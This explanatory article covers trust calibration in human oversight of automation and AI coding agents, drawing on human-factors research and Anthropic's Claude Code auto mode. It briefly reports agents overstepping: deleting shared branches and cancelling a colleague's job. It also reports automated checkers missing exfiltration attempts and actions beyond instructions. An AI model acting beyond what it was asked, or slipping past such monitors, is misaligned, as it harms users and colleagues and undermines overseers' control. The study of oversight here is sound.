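# Trust Calibration in Human Oversight of Automated and AI Systems

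## What is calibrated trust, and why does human oversight depend on it?

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in a machine to how well the machine performs. Engineers and psychologists began studying it in the 1980s, as automatic controls spread through cockpits, power stations and chemical plants, and it now concerns anyone who supervises an artificial intelligence (AI) system. For example, a software developer may use an AI coding agent, a program built on a language model that writes code and proposes commands to run on the developer's computer. The agent prompts the developer to approve or reject each command before it runs.

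Most of these commands are harmless, but some would do damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 engineering post about the company's coding agent, describes a user who asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user wanted to cancel a computing job, and the agent picked the job whose name matched best, which could have belonged to a colleague. A developer who trusts the agent too much approves such commands, while one who trusts it too little scrutinizes every harmless file listing and loses the time the agent was supposed to save.

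Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click by reflex. That may well be right, but the approval rate alone cannot establish it. If 97 commands in 100 are safe, a developer who stops the three bad ones has the same approval rate as one who rejects three at random. In August 2026 the company made an automated check the default on most of its subscription plans, in which a second model reviews risky commands instead of the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so developers have to decide how far to trust the checker as well as the agent.

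### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The most influential account of these terms is Lee and See's (2004) review, *Trust in Automation*. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions are necessary, since a developer who could foresee exactly what each command would do, or undo it without any loss, would not need trust. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting a system's output or leaving it unchecked. Trustworthiness is how well the system performs the task in question. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, also distinguishes trust, a state of the user, from trustworthiness, a property of the machine.

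Lee and See insisted on the separation because earlier writers had used "trust" for an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, and even the vulnerable position in which a trusting person ends up. To distinguish these, they borrowed a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour, and they classed trust as an attitude. Workload, time pressure and self-confidence affect the later steps, so an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, and a developer may distrust a command but approve it because a deadline is an hour away. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi et al., 2024) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke that shows the same gap. Giving people information about an expert system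 helped them calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

Mehrotra and colleagues found no single agreed definition of appropriate trust, and *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, although the concepts differ. The latter paper also treats trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, which is a stricter test than whether the two match. If a developer happens to trust an agent to the right degree because she likes the company's reputation, her trust is not warranted by that test, and it will probably stay the same when the agent gets worse.

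Lee and See group the grounds on which people trust a machine into performance, process and purpose. Performance is the record so far, such as two hundred commands without trouble. Process is how the system works and whether its methods suit the situation, and purpose is what its designers built it to do. Drawing on research about trust between people, they conclude that trust is more robust when it has several of these bases and can be volatile when it has only one.

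### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use calibration, resolution and specificity to describe how well trust matches capability. To illustrate the differences with numbers, suppose for simplicity that a developer's trust is the percentage of an agent's commands she expects to be right.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Suppose an AI agent gets 95 of every 100 commands right. If a developer expects 95, her trust is calibrated. If she expects 99, she overtrusts the agent and is prepared for only one error per hundred commands when there will be five. If she expects 80, she distrusts it and looks for twenty errors when there are only five.

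Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If three agents get 99%, 90% and 60% of their commands right, and a developer expects 85%, 83% and 81% respectively, her average expectation equals their average performance of 83%. But her trust varies by only 4 points across agents whose accuracy varies by 39, so she underrates the best agent by 14 points and overrates the worst by 21.

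Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the system, which Lee and See call functional specificity, or to a particular time. Suppose an agent performs 1,000 actions, of which 900 are file edits, 99% of them right, and 100 are database changes, 70% of them right. Overall, it is right 96.1% of the time. A developer who trusts the agent at 96% is well calibrated to the whole but overtrusts the database changes by 26 points. This matters when she can't check everything. The agent has made 39 errors, 9 in the edits and 30 in the database changes. If she has time to check 100 actions and recognises every error she looks at, she will find about four errors by checking at random and 30 by checking the database changes. Human oversight depends on calibrated trust because people don't delegate work in order to check all of it again, and they rely on their trust to choose what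 to check.

Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows changes in a system's reliability over time. Suppose an agent is right 98% of the time for three weeks, then a faulty update lowers its accuracy to 86% in the fourth. Its average over the month is 95%. A developer whose trust stays at 95% throughout matches that average but trusts the agent too much in the fourth week, when it makes the most errors.

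Real systems are uneven in this way. In tests Anthropic published in March 2026, its automated checker missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside, and 17% of the real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. There were only 52 real cases, so the 17% represents about nine misses. Even so, a user who assumes the checker has a single error rate will probably be wrong about one task or the other. A single questionnaire rating of overall trust, which *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* finds is still common in research, would not reveal that error.

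### Misuse and disuse

Poorly calibrated trust tends to produce one of two failures, usually called misuse and disuse after a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to lapses of monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. In a single decision, overreliance means accepting wrong output, or leaving it unchecked when a check was warranted, and underreliance means rejecting or redoing correct output.

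According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often occur because designers ignore how rare the dangerous condition is when they set an alarm's sensitivity. Anthropic's checker shows the trade-off between false alarms and missed oversteps. Its fast first stage, working alone, wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding a slower second stage cut that to 0.4% but raised the share of real oversteps the checker missed from 6.6% to 17%. The false alarms from the first stage alone might well have led users to switch the checker off.

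Disuse can have causes other than distrust. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) mentions a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to keep operators from switching the process to manual. She connects this with the value people place on their own skill and the boredom of a job that carries responsibility but offers no practice.

Two further terms, automation bias and complacency, describe how misuse comes about. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or to take the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, instead of looking for evidence oneself. Complacency is monitoring an automated process less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. Mehrotra and colleagues note that early researchers used both terms for people's excessive trust in computer advice. However, the terms describe different lapses.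 A developer shows automation bias if she decides to approve a release based on the agent's statement that all tests passed, without opening the test log. A developer who has stopped reading the prompts is complacent, whatever the agent recommends. Skimming is complacent only when the risk calls for closer attention, so a glance at a harmless file listing does not count.

Complacency is also not simply the result of a trusting character. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4% of automation failures, against 18.7% for low scorers, when the automation's reliability was constant. They conjecture that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust.

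### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Parasuraman and Riley used the term "abuse" for when designers and managers automate tasks without regard for the effect on human performance, making the operator's role a by-product of the automation. Bainbridge had described the consequences fourteen years earlier in a paper mainly about industrial process plants.

She argues that a designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer cannot work out how to automate. The operator must then check that the automatic system is working and, when it is not, take over or call someone more experienced.

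Taking over requires skill, and automation removes the practice that maintains it. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, whereas a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. An operator who has only been monitoring may have become a novice again. Operators also forget what they know about the plant, because people retrieve best what they use often. They also need a picture of what the process is currently doing, which takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it. Someone who must step in suddenly doesn't have this picture. Operators usually have to step in when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling, so they need to be more skilled than average even though automation has eroded their skills.

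Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's research on vigilance, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail, and an operator will not closely monitor equipment that has worked well for a long time. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

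A deeper difficulty is how the operator should judge the computer's decisions. The owners installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task", because if the owners installed the computer to make up for inadequate human judgement, it is unclear why human judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

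She concludes that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training. Her remedies include a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator, though no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. She also observes that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

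*Ironies of Automation* is an argument with supporting studies, and some of its steps fit the developer better than others. A permission prompt waits for an answer, so the developer doesn't face the time pressure that defeats the plant operator. Prompts also arrive constantly and only the dangerous ones are rare, whereas the operator watches a display that hardly changes. The steps about skill and current knowledge apply to the developer more easily. A developer who has let an agent write the code for a month probably knows that code less well when she has to decide whether a command will damage it. These steps may also help explain the high rejection rate for plans, because a plan gives the reader something to think through, though plans may simply contain more to disagree with.

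### When several safeguards stand together

Human monitoring is rarely the only safeguard. An assurance mechanism is anything that gives grounds for confidence in a system, such as a test, a proof, a signature, an automated monitor or a human reviewer.

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. Such a proof can show, for example, that a program never writes outside its own area of memory, whatever input it receives. The proof covers only what the specification states, and only under the proof's assumptions.

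A digital signature is data that a sender computes from a file and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but a correctly signed program may still contain many mistakes.

In human monitoring, a person watches a process or reviews its output and can stop it, correct it or call for help. They may notice a kind of failure that nobody thought to specify. Their detection rate, the share of actual errors they catch, depends on attention and practice, both of which automation erodes, according to Bainbridge.

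Confidence in one safeguard can be a good reason to spend less effort on another. If a proof rules out memory errors, a reviewer can stop looking for them and spend the time on the rest of the program. But she may also become less careful about what the proof doesn't cover, such as whether the program deletes the right files. Or a failed signature check may lead her to doubt a sound proof. In both cases her trust lacks functional specificity, because she extends her judgment of one part to the whole. Bainbridge passed on a related warning from research on computer aids that people must know which tasks the computer is handling and how, or they will have the same problems as a team that hasn't settled who is responsible for what.

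The developer with an automated checker is part of such a team. Anthropic's agent goes back to asking for manual approval once the checker has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. She then sees few prompts, and they come from sessions where the checker has repeatedly blocked actions, so they deserve more care than the routine requests she used to get. In practice she may give them more care, or she may give them less because a checker is also at work. How much she should give depends on what the checker misses and whether she would miss the same things.

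## How can anyone tell whether an overseer's trust is calibrated?

The simplest way to learn how much a developer trusts her coding agent is to ask her. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures of competent AI use, describes a 12-item trust scale built by psychologists and a three-item short version, both of which still work with current AI. People's scores changed when researchers varied how trustworthy the system was, and the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. But researchers can't use either scale to determine whether a given score is the right one. Even if they know that an agent gets 95% of its commands right, they can't say whether its user should answer 5 or 6 out of 7.

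Researchers can get round this by asking for a percentage, which they can compare with the system's record. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, 418 British adults each saw 15 AI assessments of skin lesions and used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in each assessment, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. Correlations between the three ratings ranged from .87 to .93, so participants were probably reporting the same general impression in all three. The study found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases, though its statistical models for that question did not fit reliably.

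### Why stated trust and actual reliance diverge

Researchers can also measure trust by watching what people do. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of methods, sorts the measures into self-report, behavioural and physiological. Behavioural measures include how often people follow a recommendation, hand over a task they could do themselves, or override the machine.

In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) compared questionnaire answers with behaviour in 17 US Army aviators. Each aviator handled four simulated cockpit tasks at once and could switch on automation for any of them, which was 70% reliable in some trials and 90% in others. Neither the aviators' general readiness to trust technology nor their trust ratings after each trial predicted how long they left the automation on. They used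 the 70% automation about as much as the 90% automation. They handed over tracking and resource management more often than the other tasks, and they followed prompts to switch on the automation more often when their workload was high.

Seventeen people are too few to rule out a moderate link, but larger bodies of evidence don't show a strong one either. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed the literature and found that the average correlation between the two across people was quite low. When experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as people's dependence on it. At the higher end, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of .425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, which means that stated reliance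 accounts for only 18% of the variation in behaviour.

One reason for the gap is that people often have no real choice. Chancey and Handley, in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, propose that trust affects dependence only when the operator has a salient choice and runs some risk. A developer whose employer requires her to use an agent will use it whether or not she trusts it. Convenience also affects reliance. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on the AI, partly because social barriers kept them from asking the experts. An interviewer who heard only about their low trust in AI would have expected them to rely on it too little.

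### Two rates

In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, Williams (2026) reduces the measurement of reliance to two rates for a given tool and task: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output (the detection rate). Many experiments report other measures, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two common ones. The agreement fraction is the share of a person's decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, that neither measure accounts for whether the system was right.

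Suppose two reviewers, Ada and Ben, each check the same 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. Each rejects 30.

| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Wrong outputs caught, of 50 | 28 | 3 |
| Detection rate | 56% | 6% |
| Correct outputs rejected, of 950 | 2 | 27 |
| Correct output accepted | 99.8% | 97.2% |
| Errors left among 970 approved outputs | 22 (2.3%) | 47 (4.8%) |

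Both approve as often as users of Anthropic's coding agent do, but Ben's work has almost no value. The error rate was 5% before he started and 4.8% afterwards, and rejecting 30 outputs at random would have caught one or two errors.

Overall accuracy is also a poor guide when errors are rare, although 16 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review report it. Ada decides correctly on 97.6% of the outputs and Ben on 92.6%, but someone who approved all 1,000 without reading them would be correct on 95%.

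### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates a reviewer's ability to tell right from wrong output (sensitivity) from her general readiness to reject (bias). The theory assumes that each output seems more or less suspicious to the reviewer, and that she rejects everything above some cutoff. Wrong outputs seem more suspicious on average, but some right outputs seem more suspicious than some wrong ones. Sensitivity is the distance between the average suspicion for right outputs and for wrong outputs, in units of the spread within each group. Bias is where the reviewer puts the cutoff.

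If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, sensitivity, usually written d′, is

d′ = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of correct outputs rejected),

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations. For Ada this is z(0.56) − z(0.0021) = 0.15 + 2.86, or about 3.0. For Ben it is z(0.06) − z(0.028) = −1.55 + 1.90, or about 0.35. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of zero.

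Low sensitivity and a badly placed cutoff need different remedies. If their employer got both reviewers to be strict enough to catch 45 of the 50 errors, but their sensitivity stayed the same, Ada would reject about 40 correct outputs and Ben about 780. A warning against overtrust would only make Ben reject more of everything. He needs training, better information or more time.

Ada is good at spotting the agent's errors but trusts it too much, because her cutoff for approving outputs is too lenient. The best cutoff depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. With 19 correct outputs for every wrong one, hers makes sense only if rejecting a correct output does about three times as much harm as approving a wrong one. When the outputs are commands that might delete a colleague's work, approving a wrong one is far more likely to do the greater harm.

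A single score for appropriate reliance can rise even if people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether written explanations help people use AI advice, and found that they raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance. The explanations' effect on how often people followed advice also did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper therefore warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart. When most advice is right, people can achieve the same kind of gain by accepting more advice in general.

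### What would the person have decided alone?

The two rates do not show how a person reached a decision. Someone who accepts correct advice may have weighed it, or may have held the same opinion already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore asked people to answer a question, see the AI's advice and then answer again. They count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ, and they compute two shares:

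- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the first answer was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the person kept the first answer.

A perfect user would score 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. In an experiment using these measures, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake with the help of AI advice, and the researchers chose the cases so that half the advice was wrong. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% among people who saw only the advice and 38.9% among those who also saw which words had influenced it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% in the first group and 69.5% in the second, which was not a significant difference.

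Schemmer and colleagues' results give little support to their interpretation of high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. A self-reliance of 71.9% means that people switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. Most of the time they kept their first answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. In signal-detection terms, their sensitivity was about 0.04 without explanations and 0.23 with them.

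These measures are hard to use on an overseer at work. A developer who reads a permission prompt has not first written her own version of the command, and requiring her to write one would change the behaviour being measured. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* cites experiments in which people overrelied on advice less when they committed to a judgement before seeing it. The measures also leave out every case in which person and machine make the same mistake, which a reviewer is especially likely to let through. The plain detection rate is therefore more useful for safety, while Schemmer and colleagues' measures are better for studying how advice affects a person's judgement.

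### Seeded errors

Computing a detection rate requires knowing how many errors there were, which nobody knows at work. Ada and Ben's employer could examine the outputs they rejected and would learn that Ada was right about 28 of them and Ben about three. This check would be informative and take little effort, but it wouldn't show how many errors each of them missed. Rechecking 100 randomly chosen approved outputs would turn up about two errors from Ada's pile and five from Ben's, too few to tell the reviewers apart with any confidence.

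A seeded error is a known error that someone places among the real cases, so the employer knows in advance how many there are. With 20 of them, Ada would catch about 11 and Ben about one. An employer needs only a few seeded errors to expose a bad reviewer, but many to show that a reviewer is very good.

Suppose a reviewer catches all of n seeded errors. If her true miss rate is m and each catch is independent, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on her miss rate is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%, because a reviewer with a higher miss rate would get a perfect score less often than that. Solving (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05 gives m ≈ 3/n, since ln 0.05 ≈ −3. A perfect score on 20 seeded errors therefore shows only that the miss rate is probably below about 15%. Showing that it is below 5% takes a perfect score on 60, and showing that it is below 1% takes one on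 300. If the reviewer misses one of the 60, the upper bound rises to about 8%, and she would need to catch 92 of 93 to get it back under 5%. At one seeded error per hundred outputs, a test with 60 seeded errors requires 6,000 outputs.

The bound applies only to the kind of error tested. Williams distinguishes errors of commission in legal drafting, such as an invented citation, from errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent the draft never mentions. A reviewer can check a citation against a database, but nothing in the text shows the reviewer what is missing. A lawyer who catches 60 invented citations out of 60 may still miss most omissions. To test for those, someone would have to remove something important from a sound draft.

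Reviewers may also act differently because they know about the test. If they can recognise the seeded errors, perhaps because the same colleague writes them all and favours one type of bug, their score is a poor measure of how well they catch real ones. If they know only that some errors are fakes, they may read everything more carefully. The measured rate is then accurate while the seeding lasts but probably too high for the months after it stops. An employer can check for this extra care by comparing the time reviewers spend on ordinary outputs and the number they reject in weeks with and without seeding. Permanent seeding largely avoids the problem, because reviewers then always work under test conditions. Seeding also makes errors more common, and people who find an error every hour may stay more alert than those who find one every month.

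Laboratory studies have the same difficulty to a greater degree. The participants who judged hotel reviews knew they were in a study, earned 12 cents for each correct answer and received wrong advice half the time. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis examined, 20 used novices and seven simulated the AI system. Detection rates from such experiments are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how many errors a professional will catch in routine work.

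### Measuring the gap while people work

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, tried to measure miscalibration while the user works. Their prototype, a chatbot for legal, financial and hiring tasks, keeps two running scores between 0 and 1. The human score, H, estimates the user's trust. About 85% of its weight comes from whether she accepts each response, and the rest comes from her ratings. The machine score, M, estimates the system's trustworthiness. It starts at 0.925, the underlying model's result on a general knowledge test, and changes when a hidden observer records a strength or a flaw.

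The gap is H − M. If it is above a threshold, the prototype flags overtrust and prompts the user to verify the output carefully. If it is below the negative of that threshold, the prototype flags undertrust and displays a message that the system generally performs well. Ding and colleagues set the threshold at 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial ones and 0.08 for hiring, so that the prototype would react to smaller gaps where they judged the risk to be higher.

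This arrangement assumes that H and M are on the same scale. All 15 participants were classed as undertrusting before they had read any responses, because their questionnaire answers averaged 0.658 and the model's test score was 0.925. But agreement with statements about trust and the share of exam questions a model gets right are different quantities, and subtracting one from the other doesn't show that anyone trusts too little. Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, propose a computer game that avoids part of this problem. Players choose what percentage of the pieces on a conveyor belt to hand to a robot that can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of them, so reliance and capability have the same unit, though few real jobs can be divided this neatly.

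A threshold of 0.06 also requires both scores to be accurate to within a few hundredths. Estimating a success rate near 90% to within 6 percentage points takes roughly 100 graded outputs, but a session with the prototype averaged about ten steps. The scheme also requires a gap of a given size to mean the same thing in every setting. The legal sessions had the strictest threshold but crossed it least often, on 64% of steps, compared with 82% in the financial sessions. Overall, the prototype found miscalibration on 103 of the 144 steps.

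Timing also caused errors. In one legal session the observer recorded a flaw, M fell to 0.492, and the gap jumped to +0.384, the largest overtrust of the session. The participant had not yet seen the flawed response, and her score fell too once she had. Ding and colleagues conclude that such a system should compare the evidence behind the two scores, not the scores, and should report no calibration state until it has evidence about the task at hand.

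### Is trust the wrong target?

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* objects to the whole idea of calibrating trust. It describes a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and injures her head. Her trust was calibrated because the recommendation was trustworthy, but perhaps she should have been asking whether to wait, turn back or look for shelter.

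According to the paper, calibration makes sense only when someone can say which outputs are correct, the standard of correctness does not change, and the goals and options are already settled. Decision theorists call such problems small worlds. Many decisions for which people now consult AI do not meet these conditions, and the advice may change what the person wants. Asking whether to trust the AI in those cases can distract from working out how to approach the decision.

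Nobody needs to measure trust, which answers part of this objection. Williams notes that the rules that set lawyers' duties never mention trust, because law regulates conduct, not attitudes. The rules require lawyers to verify output in proportion to the tool and the task, and the two rates measure how well that verification works. The comparison of Ada and Ben doesn't depend on how either of them feels about the agent.

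The rest of the objection applies to reliance as much as to trust, because a detection rate also needs a known set of errors. Anyone would count an invented citation as an error, or a command that deletes the wrong branch. But a plan for restructuring a program may be good or bad depending on what the developer wants, and she may work that out only while reading it. The paper argues that a more exact theory, with a stated value for every outcome, would not solve the problem, because such a theory works only once the decision problem is settled. The calculation of Ada's best cutoff has this limit, since it requires someone to decide how bad each kind of mistake is.

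The paper proposes judging the process instead, including whether the person considered the right goals and options. By its own account, this is hard to accept in practice, because most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success after her injury, however well she had reasoned. Calibration is still useful, according to the paper, where the problem is well defined. An employer can therefore plant errors among an agent's commands and measure what reviewers catch, but has no comparable test for whether the reviewers were right to approve the agent's plans.

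## Why do people stop checking automation that usually works?

NASA's reporting system for aviation incidents had a category for pilot "complacency" by 1976, but the first experimental evidence that steady automation makes people worse at catching its failures came later, in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). In a flight simulation with 40 participants, people caught far fewer of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant than when it kept changing.

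### The 1993 experiment

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues had already described the comparison in a 1992 report for the US Navy, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. Twenty-four adults each handled three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level, and watched four gauges for a pointer that had moved off centre. A program also monitored the gauges. It detected most faults, lit a red warning and corrected them. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

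Each ten-minute block contained sixteen faults, and participants worked through twelve blocks over four sessions. In the constant condition, the program caught the same number in every block, 14 of 16 (87.5%) for some participants and 9 of 16 (56.25%) for others. In the variable condition, it alternated between these two levels. The experimenters told all participants that the program was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it.

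The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block. In every later block, the variable group caught more of the faults the program had missed. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. When the experimenters switched the program off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but never reached the variable group's level, although both groups had done the task equally well by hand.

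Within the constant group, people whose program missed seven faults in every block were about as poor at catching them as people whose program missed two, and the difference was not significant. This surprised the researchers, who concluded that consistency mattered more than reliability. But the subgroups were small and the range of reliability was narrow. *Operators' adaptation to imperfect automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) summarises a 2007 experiment by Bailey and Scerbo that used automation that was 87%, 98% or 99.7% reliable. As reliability rose, people monitored the automation less and caught fewer of its misses, and more time with the system did not help.

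The 1992 procedure may have contributed to the result, because the simulation reset the gauge after ten seconds if nobody caught a fault. A participant who caught a fault saw the pointer jump back to the centre, but one who was looking elsewhere might never learn of it. So people who seldom looked would have thought the program was better than it was. A developer is in the same position if a bad command does damage that nobody discovers for weeks.

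### Competing tasks

Parasuraman and colleagues found that when the gauges were the only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied. When people had other tasks, they most likely missed failures because the joystick and the fuel tanks drew their attention away from the gauges. The experimenters encouraged this by telling participants to concentrate on those two manual tasks. The position of the gauges on the screen did not cause the misses. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) describes a 1997 replication in which the gauges were in the centre, and people using automation of constant reliability still missed its failures.

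Competition for attention can't be the whole explanation, since both groups had the same tasks and instructions. The variable group also did just as well with the joystick and the fuel, so it did not monitor better by neglecting those tasks.

People adjust their attention according to how much help they get. Onnasch and colleagues gave 65 students a similar set of tasks, with either no alarm or one that caught between 69% and 94% of faults. Counting the faults that person and alarm caught together, every group with an alarm did better on the monitoring task than the group without one. But the group with the worst alarm had to give monitoring more attention, and its performance on another task suffered. In an earlier study of drone control, people with an alarm that was 60% reliable watched the task more closely than people with no alarm, but still did worse at it.

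### Vigilance and rare errors

People become worse at detecting signals over a long watch, an effect called vigilance decline that Mackworth's research on uneventful displays made famous. Some psychologists have attributed it to low arousal or to mindlessness caused by monotony. Grier (2003) argues that watching is hard work and that prolonged effort drains the capacity to do it. Consistent with this, people in some studies reported more fatigue, restlessness and headaches as a watch went on. If Grier is right, shorter spells of checking should help more than telling people to concentrate.

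The 1993 result does not look like vigilance decline. Both groups watched for the same time, and the variable group's lead grew over successive blocks. People who had only the gauges to watch did well, although theirs was the most monotonous condition. Vigilance decline also doesn't fit the results of a 1989 air traffic control simulation, in which an automated aid failed twice over two hours and participants responded faster to the second failure.

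People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This is called the low-prevalence effect, and it can occur even in people who are not tired. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

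Signal detection theory accounts for part of this. Take a reviewer as sensitive as Ada, with a d′ of 3, who wants to make as few mistakes as possible in total. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, her best cutoff lies

d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

above the average suspicion for correct outputs. When half the outputs are wrong, the cutoff is 1.5 and she misses 7% of the errors. When one in a hundred is wrong, it is 3.03 and she misses 51%. She can tell right from wrong output as well as before, but an output now has to look much worse before rejecting it is a good bet. The best cutoff is lower if a missed error does more harm than a false rejection. People who search for rare targets also learn to give up sooner, because "nothing there" is nearly always the right answer, and then they may miss errors that a longer look would have revealed.

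The rarity of failures doesn't explain the 1993 result either, since people with seven failures to find in each block did no better than people with two. It may well explain part of Bailey and Scerbo's result, because automation that is 99.7% reliable leaves very few failures to find.

### A run of successes

Parasuraman and colleagues explained their result with what the psychologist Ellen Langer called premature cognitive commitment. A person forms an impression of a device when they first use it, and each similar encounter reinforces it. Users have no reason to reconsider that impression if a program performs identically in every block, but they do if it gets worse every other block. Of the mechanisms discussed so far, this one best fits the difference between the groups, although the experimenters did not measure what participants believed about the program.

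In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had engineering students run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule while an automated aid diagnosed each fault. In a group that saw only correct diagnoses at first, trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks. The researchers describe a loop in which good advice raises trust, higher trust reduces checking, and people check even less if nothing bad happens. Someone who has stopped checking finds out about an error only if it does visible damage, so they can miss the evidence that would lead them to check again.

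Twenty correct diagnoses in a row are weak evidence of a low error rate, by the same formula as for seeded errors. Still, these students' results do not support the idea that each success makes people less careful. Among those who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 followed its first wrong diagnosis when it came after five correct ones, and three of 22 did when it came after twenty. The difference could easily be due to chance.

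### One model of complacency and automation bias

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, combine these mechanisms in one model centred on attention. In their model, characteristics of the automation (such as constant reliability), the situation (such as competing tasks) and the person together determine how far someone withdraws attention from the information that would reveal a failure. Prinzel studied one personal characteristic, confidence in one's own monitoring, and found that it reduced complacency but made people worse at managing their workload.

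While automation works, people can watch it less closely without harm, and the good results encourage them to watch it even less. When the automation fails, this inattention can lead to complacency or automation bias, so Parasuraman and Manzey treat the two as overlapping results of the same process. Both occur in experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not remove complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

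The model explains why no single mechanism accounts for all the experiments. But it includes so many interacting causes that it could fit almost any result. It does not predict how many checks a given reviewer will skip or specify how many she should make.

### When does a check pay for itself?

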